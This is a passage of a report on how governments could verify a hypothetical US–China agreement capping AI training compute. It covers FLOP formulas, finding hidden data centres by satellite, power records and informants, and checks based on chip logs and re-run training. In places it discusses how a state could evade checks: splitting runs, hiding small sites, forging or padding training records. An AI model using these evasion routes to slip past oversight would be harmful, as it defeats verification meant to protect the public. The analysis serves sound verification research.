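# Verifying agreements on AI computing power: methods, costs and commitment

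## What a compute agreement limits and what a check must show

In a compute agreement, governments or companies agree to limit AI development by limiting computing power. "Compute" covers both the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. Developers use compute for training, which builds or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for its users. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the most capable models have tended to come from them, so a limit on the size of training runs also roughly limits what developers can build. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the agreement.

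A limit on dangerous abilities would address governments' concerns more directly than a limit on compute, but they would struggle to check it. Researchers cannot yet read the inner workings of a frontier model well enough to prove much about them to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Algorithms and data are also hard to police, because anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can refuse to ship, and few companies can make them. According to the Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits,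 and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need heavy cooling equipment, though smaller sites blend in with ordinary buildings.

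Compute remains a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a less accurate one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that models can gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer and by training on data from other models. The compute used in the original training run reflects these gains poorly. Better algorithms also get more ability from the same compute. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but they would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of danger.

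### The reference agreement

No compute agreement between the United States and China exists. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Trump told reporters that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not say what they were or how they would apply. The two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained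 how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In a hypothetical deal, which this report calls the reference agreement, the United States and China each promise to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. This amount is the compute threshold. An undeclared run above it is a breach, but a declared run can be any size. Each country also reports every data centre large enough for a run above the threshold, because nobody can check a list of runs without knowing where runs could happen.

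The threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission relies on developers' own estimates, but it can demand information, test models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The US and Chinese governments have no such powers over each other's developers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), even the domestic rules in the AI Act and the former US Executive Order 14110 did not establish an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or find undisclosed runs.

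### From chips and hours to FLOP

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, gives a formula for the size of a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. U is well below 100 per cent because chips stand idle while data moves through memory or one calculation waits on another. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models.

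Take 10,000 H100s that run for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The Commission's figure for an H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run is just above the threshold, so its owner must declare it. At 39 per cent utilisation, the total would fall just below 10²⁵ and the owner would not have to declare the run. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips were used and how long the run lasted would still need to know the utilisation.

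A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach the threshold in about three days, 1,000 in nearly ten months, and 100 in eight years. Erben and colleagues report that leading training runs usually last two to four months and that a run of more than a year is unlikely. A site with 100 chips is therefore unlikely to reach the threshold on its own, while a site with 1,000 could do so slowly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 68 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

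A second formula uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). For the Llama model, this shortcut came within about 6 per cent of a more detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend checking the two formulas against each other. If the owner of the 10,000 chips declares a model with 110 billion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the chip time. If the declared model were half that size, half the chip time would be unexplained.

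Both sums depend on what counts as training. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer discards, but leaves out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Erben and colleagues' own framework would leave synthetic data out, although they concede that the text of the AI Act suggests including it. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically work about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format assumed above, so the same 10,000 chips could cross the threshold in about 15 days. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Such looseness is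 tolerable in a filing rule backed by a regulator, but rivals could exploit each loose definition to carry out a run that their agreement was meant to forbid.

Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to set limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some also limit the speed of a group of connected chips.

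| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
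| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand. A speed limit sets the breakout time, which is the time between a decision to break an agreement and reaching what it forbids. A speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second is the peak output of about 10,000 H100s, and at 40 per cent utilisation a cluster of that speed would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, would need nine and a half months.

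Any fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which would mean a sixteenfold rise in two years. A threshold that once covered a few training runs then comes to cover many, while better algorithms make the runs below it more capable.

### Three tasks for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work by whether chips are already in a monitored facility, newly made, or at an unreported location.

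Monitoring succeeds when no monitored facility uses its chips in a way the agreement forbids. Under the reference agreement, inspectors would have to establish that declared runs match their declarations and that the remaining chips are not being used for a large undeclared training run. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms (2026) explains, so inspectors cannot rely on an owner's word that a building does "only inference". MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, suggests checking activity logs, rerunning a sample of the work on trusted chips, and measuring power use and network traffic. If these methods do not give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and verifying that they stay off.

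Every new chip in scope must also end up in a monitored facility, which requires a record of each one from fabrication through packaging to installation. The concentrated supply chain makes this feasible. As before, there is a blunt fallback, which is to halt production at any plant where tracking fails.

The remaining task is to find chips that an owner never declared. It succeeds only if no facility above the threshold remains unknown, and it has no fallback, since nobody can cut the power to a building they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a breach falls. It gets easier if the tracking of new chips works, because the hidden stock then cannot grow and the main search takes place once, when the agreement starts. But MIRI warns that strict monitoring of big sites gives a cheat a reason to spread training over many small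 ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the measures are technically possible, but not how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement is genuine. This gap matters for the reference agreement because even a perfect register of Chinese chips would not reassure the United States if China alone controlled it.

### False alarms, missed runs and time

A check can accuse a party that has kept the agreement (a false alarm) or clear one that has broken it (a missed violation). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one data centre out of 1,000 hides a forbidden run, and that a check catches 90 per cent of such runs but also flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. It would raise about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. Each false alarm may lead to an inspection that the innocent party resents, and after enough of them a real alarm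 may get no response.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recommend combining methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another. The way they are combined affects how many violations are missed and how many false alarms are raised. With two independent checks of the quality just described, an inspectorate that acts on either alarm misses only 1 per cent of violations but faces about 97 false alarms. If it acts only when both checks raise an alarm, it faces two or three false alarms but misses 19 per cent of violations. It is also optimistic to assume that the checks are independent, since a data centre inside a power station could defeat both a search for unusual electricity use and a search for heat.

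Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "reliable" and "early", meaning before the cheating country has gained a meaningful advantage. That can leave little time, since a site with 100,000 H100s crosses the reference threshold in three days and reaches ten times the threshold in a month. A quarterly inspection might prove the breach beyond doubt, but by then the owner has a finished model, which can be carried out of the building on a disk. Detection, confirmation and response must all happen within the breakout time.

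### Four kinds of cost

Money is the most obvious thing a check requires, but estimates vary so widely that they barely narrow down the amount. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert views on verification hardware that would work between states, and these ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

Checks also reduce the computing power available for permitted work. Repeat runs occupy chips, limits on network speed slow the work, and chips that nobody can verify may have to stand idle. Switching off 10,000 H100s for 30 days gives up about as much computing as the whole run in the worked example.

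Exposing secrets may matter more than either. An inspector who can confirm what a chip is doing may also learn the code, the training data or the model itself, and the Board notes that even a data centre's location and capacity can reveal strategic information. Checks also take time to build and can hold up legitimate work while inspectors finish theirs. A party can often reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. According to MIRI, human inspectors could start almost at once, but they need access to the buildings. Chips that report on themselves would reveal less, but the Board expects them to take a few years to develop and install widely.

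Whether the reference agreement could work therefore depends on three questions. The first is what each government can confirm about the other's chips, at what cost and how soon. The second is whether an expensive check can serve as a commitment device, an arrangement by which a party makes its own later breach harder or more expensive. The money may instead be lost whether or not the party complies. The third is whether the checks can end. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to reach more actors and cost more as the compute needed for a breach falls, so an inspectorate set up for a few giant data centres would have a continuing reason to grow.

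## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

The owner of an undeclared data centre will not admit inspectors, so a rival has to start with evidence it can gather from a distance: sales records, satellite images, electricity use and the accounts of people who work there. Finding these sites is the only verification task with no fallback. This evidence all weakens as sites get smaller, and much of it starts to fail below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

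### Following the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates who owns the world's AI chips. From its data, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78 per cent) to particular companies, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

These "chips" are counted in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

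Epoch AI (2026) traces chips to owners by combining Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and figures for buyers' capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, so an American search for undeclared sites in China would start with an estimate of how many Huawei chips exist but no list of who has them.

The estimates also have wide margins. Epoch AI's range for Google's in-house chips is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that gap of 1.4 million is larger than the total it attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the unassigned stock, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about seven hours.

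Even a complete list of owners would not show where the chips are or who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so a sales record often names the cloud company rather than the developer using the chips.

Governments can also search records that private researchers lack. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking in customs data for chip imports far above what a region's declared sites need, and asking banks to flag unusual hardware purchases. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment. But in these records, a cloud company or university that buys in bulk looks the same as a buyer supplying an undeclared data centre, and customs data don't include chips that a country makes and installs at home.

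### Looking for cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. When analysts at Epoch AI search satellite images for AI data centres, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Permits and other documents often give a precise address. Repeated images show when builders clear the land and add roofs.

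The images can show a site's cooling equipment and whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 16 megawatts of computing equipment, where analysts counted 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts saw coloured smears left in the picture by moving fans on one building's cooling towers, and judged that the building was running.

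Analysts can also use satellite images to check what owners say about sites they have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company statements with images of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. At both sites, activity did not match the announcements.

Thermal cameras show which parts of a site are giving off heat, but not what the machines are computing. SatVu, a company that takes thermal images from space, demonstrated its 3.5-metre resolution on a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The image showed heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, all of which an AI data centre would also have.

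Epoch AI's map gives some idea of how much a search of public sources can find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the mapped sites held 15 per cent of all AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten apply that share to the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That total appears to be a later count, since Epoch AI's total in January 2026 was only a little over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

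The share has probably risen since. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 96 sites with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five with the most compute together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the earlier world total of 20.2 million, although the world total will have grown too.

This is good evidence that researchers can find very large sites using public sources. But Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, and most of those it highlights are in the United States. Even there, 404 Media notes, state and local laws differ on how much construction information the public can see. The map is therefore little help in judging how well a search would find a 10-megawatt building in a country that publishes no permits.

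### Why smaller sites are harder to find

The most direct evidence on smaller sites comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the only four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

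Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognised half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were only ten, a program that catches 90 per cent of sites would find them all about a third of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size at which the program starts to fail might be well below 10.

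Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt threshold by pointing to cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. At that rate, though, a region with 100,000 small commercial buildings would still have 3,000 with a tower of some kind.

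The owner of a data centre with 1,000 H100s can cool it with air-cooled chillers, the long boxes on roofs or concrete pads that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A data centre with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container with the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but their pictures show the same ordinary equipment, and they need access to the other country's airspace.

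| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
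| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of mid-sized commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from *Compute at Scale* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The range for 10 megawatts is a 70 per cent confidence interval. Pilz and Heim warn that it is probably too low because their data lack many Chinese sites and many data centres that companies run for themselves.

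Because of these limits, satellites might miss a site large enough to break the reference agreement. The largest site that Clymer's program missed was 3.2 megawatts, and a site of that size could hold about 3,200 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months, an ordinary length for a leading training run.

More efficient chips widen the gap, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use, while the agreement is based on computation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s and a power capacity of 824 megawatts. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt building would hold the equivalent of about 12,400 H100s.

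### Electricity records

Data centres draw high, nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An investigator with a utility's records could look for that pattern. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use. In the worked example from the previous section, 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts for 30 days would use 7.2 gigawatt-hours. A similar reading elsewhere could come from a training run near the threshold, but it could equally come from a month of inference or bitcoin mining. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

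Many other businesses have the same flat load. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip factories and chemical plants also run around the clock. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.

The records are also hard for a rival to get. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this method needs the utility's cooperation, which an American investigator could not expect from a Chinese grid company. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage and devices that measure activity on the grid. A utility's records and staff cannot reveal a site that generates its own power, as some legitimate data centres now do.

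Electricity records are still useful alongside images. A building that looks like a warehouse may use more electricity than any warehouse would. Images may also show that a factory with high electricity use lacks the cooling equipment a data centre needs.

Two other kinds of sensing are less useful. Intelligence services can monitor network traffic, but the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site and is barely visible outside it. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them near the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see ground sensors as a way to confirm suspicions about a location that another method has identified.

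### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees, contractors or neighbours might know about an undeclared site, and they can report what a building is for, which overhead images cannot show. Wasil and colleagues propose encouraging such reports with anonymous channels, legal protection, job protection and money. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that follow from their information. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 for misusing customers' funds, and the programme later awarded a total of $83 million to the three people who had revealed the misuse.

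That programme works inside one country's legal system, where courts can protect an informant and the guilty company pays the fine. Someone who reports a secret government data centre to a foreign power may face a charge of espionage at home. Any reward or real protection would have to come from abroad, perhaps including resettling the informant's family. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious, and a guarded building with unexplained deliveries could be a bank's data centre or a military laboratory.

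Wasil and colleagues recognise that a government might stop its employees from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews, so that talking to an inspector does not single anyone out. But interviews need the host government's permission, so inspectors cannot use them to search without its consent. Interviews would work best at declared sites, where inspectors might ask which colleagues had left and what those people were working on now.

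Staff movements could reveal a covert project because few people know how to build a frontier model. A participant makes this point in the discussion of MIRI's reply to the objection that countries would cheat by running such projects. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work. But a small site needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants.

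### How many inspections would follow

An image or a tip can show inspectors where to go, though it rarely proves a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits. The number of visits depends heavily on how often a search flags innocent sites.

Suppose that N sites need screening and h of them are breaking the agreement. A search catches a share d of the guilty sites and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones. The expected number of inspections is then:

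inspections = d × h + f × (N − h)

No published figure establishes the false-alarm rate, f, so this example assumes 1 per cent. It also assumes five guilty sites, of which the search catches four. For Pilz and Heim's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the search would lead to about 104 to 304 inspections, only four of which would find anything. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the total would be about 500 to 1,500.

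Raising the minimum size makes the search much easier. Among the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would lead to only 3 to 13 wasted visits.

A second screen would also reduce the number of inspections. Suppose investigators check every flagged site against electricity records, and this clears 90 per cent of the innocent sites but also one guilty site in five. Inspections would fall from between 104 and 304 to between about 13 and 33, and they would find roughly three of the five violations. Repeating the search every quarter need not quadruple the visits, since inspectors can keep a list of buildings they have already cleared, though they would still have to check occasionally that nobody had moved chips into them.

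These figures assume that the undeclared sites are already on a list of data centres. One commercial database, described by Bordelon of Princeton University's library, has more than 13,000 facilities, including cryptocurrency mines. But someone hiding a data centre may put it in a building that is not listed as a data centre. If investigators had to screen a million commercial buildings, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would lead to 10,000 inspections.

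Under the reference agreement, inspectors could begin with sites of around 1 megawatt, because a single site with 100 H100s is too slow to matter. Nobody has published a good count of data centres at that size. Inspectors would need to look for smaller sites if they suspected that an owner had linked many of them together, or if a later agreement set a lower threshold.

### Deliberate concealment and the single study

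Everything so far assumes that owners make no special effort to hide their data centres. A government that wanted to hide one could try to disguise the building, its heat or its power supply, and could limit how many people know about the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

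An agreement could make concealment itself a breach. Wasil and colleagues point to the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia as a model for rules that bar parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. An investigator who found that a party had deliberately hidden a building from satellites would then have grounds to complain before proving what was inside. Such a rule would be hard to apply to ordinary roofs and walls, which also hide what is inside a building.

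Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on only one piece of open research. Clymer's test shows that searching satellite images can find ordinary data centres of that size, but it does not establish the smallest detectable size. More work on the images might lower the limit, and intelligence services may already have better sensors, as well as intercepted messages and informants. Private groups have achieved a lot with commercial images alone. The Open Nuclear Network, for example, used them to identify new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

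The reply is plausible, but it gives the reference agreement only limited support. Outsiders cannot measure a secret capability, so legislators asked to approve the agreement would have to trust their own intelligence services. A government that found a hidden site might also hesitate to show its evidence, because doing so could expose an informant or reveal how detailed its satellite images are. Secrecy does help the searching side, because a government planning to cheat cannot know how small its site would have to be to escape notice.

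## Sampling chip logs and re-running declared training

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips but cannot see what the chips have computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally record its work. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) Inspectors would check whether the records from a random sample of chips fit the training the owner reported.

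### From the chip to the inspector

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in many small steps. A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of them in its memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the chip at random moments and copy its part of the weights to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of that part, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one value does. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments must be random because an owner who could predict them would load false weights just beforehand.

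The owner keeps a training record for every run. It contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Developers routinely save checkpoints anyway. At first, the owner gives inspectors only hashes of the record.

Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the owner's chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then match each hash to a training record, and the inspectors test whether the recorded training would have produced the hashed weights. Small runs need records too, because a fragment of weights does not show how big its run was. An owner who has hidden a large run must either forge a record for it or admit that there is none.

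A dishonest owner might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a seed, a short number that inspectors can use to reproduce them. That rule would need an exception for fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model, and the exception would have to require the record of the earlier run.

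Only some of this existed in 2023. Developers had hashes and checkpoints, Nvidia had used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and researchers had published early ways to test a training record. The logging firmware, the international register of chips and a reliable test for forged records were still proposals. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated this kind of scheme as needing research and development. Re-running has advanced the most since then. By late 2026, researchers could repeat some training steps on another maker's chips and get identical results.

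### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of an owner's chips did forbidden work and each of them holds a readable trace. One randomly chosen chip misses the violation with probability 1 − f, so the chance that s random samples find it is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If f is 1 per cent, 300 samples give a detection probability of about 95 per cent. If f is 0.1 per cent, 300 samples give only 26 per cent, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. The value of f depends on the size of the owner's stock. A run on 10,000 chips involves 1 per cent of a stock of one million but only 0.1 per cent of a stock of 10 million.

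Some chips in a forbidden run will hold no useful evidence. A snapshot from early in the run proves little, since the owner can claim to have stopped soon afterwards. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To be sure of catching every run above a given size, the parties would have to set the limit at half that size. Other chips will have taken no snapshot at the right time. Pausing one chip to take a snapshot can hold up all the others in the run, so Shavit assumes that each chip takes only one every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in 30 days.

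In the earlier worked example, 10,000 H100s cross the reference threshold in about 30 days. Suppose they keep training for another 30 days, and that China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents are all individual H100s. Inspectors would have to sample about 350 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding a trace from the second month.

Using fewer chips for longer would barely help the owner avoid detection. With 1,000 chips, the second half of the run would last nearly ten months, so inspectors would draw ten monthly samples instead of one. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips would make detection more likely. With 100,000 chips, the second half would take three days and only about a quarter of the chips would record anything, but ten times as many chips would be involved.

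The fast run would still be over before the next monthly sample. Shavit's estimates assume detection within 30 days of the end of a run. To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests sampling continuously and testing for a fraction of the limit, which takes more inspections.

The table gives Shavit's estimates of the inspections needed each year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. They assume H100s running at peak speed. Real runs need more chips than that, which makes them easier to find.

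| Limit on training | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (the size of GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates about 232,000 inspections a year for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, about 50% more than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the count used earlier. The rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is the weaker assumption, because the job does not yet exist and the rate is a guess.

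### Testing the training record

Repeating a whole run would show whether its record is genuine, but it would take as much computation as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, re-run short segments instead. An inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. The segment passes if the two sets of weights differ by little compared with how far the weights moved during the segment.

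This method comes from earlier research on "proof of learning", and other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed verification. Some forgeries relied on choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. Choi and colleagues block these by deriving both from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data changes the whole order.

They also found that a model briefly retains the data it has just been trained on better than other data. An inspector can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the owner claims to have used just before it. This requires running the model but not training it. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, these checks take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, and re-running any segments adds to that.

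Choi and colleagues tried forgeries mainly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. When they spliced two runs together, the weights jumped at the join. When they filled the gap with invented checkpoints, the memory test detected them. That test also detected segments in which the trainer had skipped part of the declared data. It could not detect undeclared data that the trainer had added, but re-running the affected segment revealed it, even when the addition was only 5 per cent and came from a different source. The researchers used four random seeds for the test of added data and 20 for skipped data, which is too few to show how often an honest developer would fail.

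Their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious weakness if an agreement bans particular data, or if inspectors are looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a few training examples can create. It matters less for a compute threshold, because 1 per cent more data makes a run only about 1 per cent larger.

Overstatement is more dangerous for the reference agreement. An owner might claim that 10,000 chips spent a month on a declared run when 5,000 would have been enough, and use the other 5,000 for a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a framework published in 2025, requires owners to show that all large-scale computing went to permitted activities, so invented work in one record could hide a violation elsewhere. The test for skipped data addresses this kind of overstatement.

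*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on error rates, though only for tiny networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The trainer publishes hashes of the checkpoints during training, and the verifier later re-runs randomly chosen segments. The verifier also trains a reference model and compares its statistics with those of the submitted run.

Across 2,700 runs, the system rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest ones. Its F1 scores, which reflect both missed violations and false alarms, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. The statistical comparison could not recognise fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, so re-running had to catch them. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of one full retraining, mainly because of the reference model. That would be impractical as a routine check on frontier models, but re-running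 the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

The sampling formula applies to segments as well as chips. If half of a run's segments are fabricated, re-running five at random gives a 97 per cent chance of finding a fake. If only 1 per cent are fabricated, an inspector would have to re-run about 260 out of 1,000 for a 95 per cent chance, which takes about a quarter of the original computing. Finding small changes therefore takes far more computing than finding gross overstatement.

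Owners must commit to their records before they know which segments or tests the inspectors will choose. Shavit notes that inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Inspectors could also start checking before training ends. *PoTS* (2025) proposes checking individual steps during the run, which would leave more time to respond.

### Why honest results can differ

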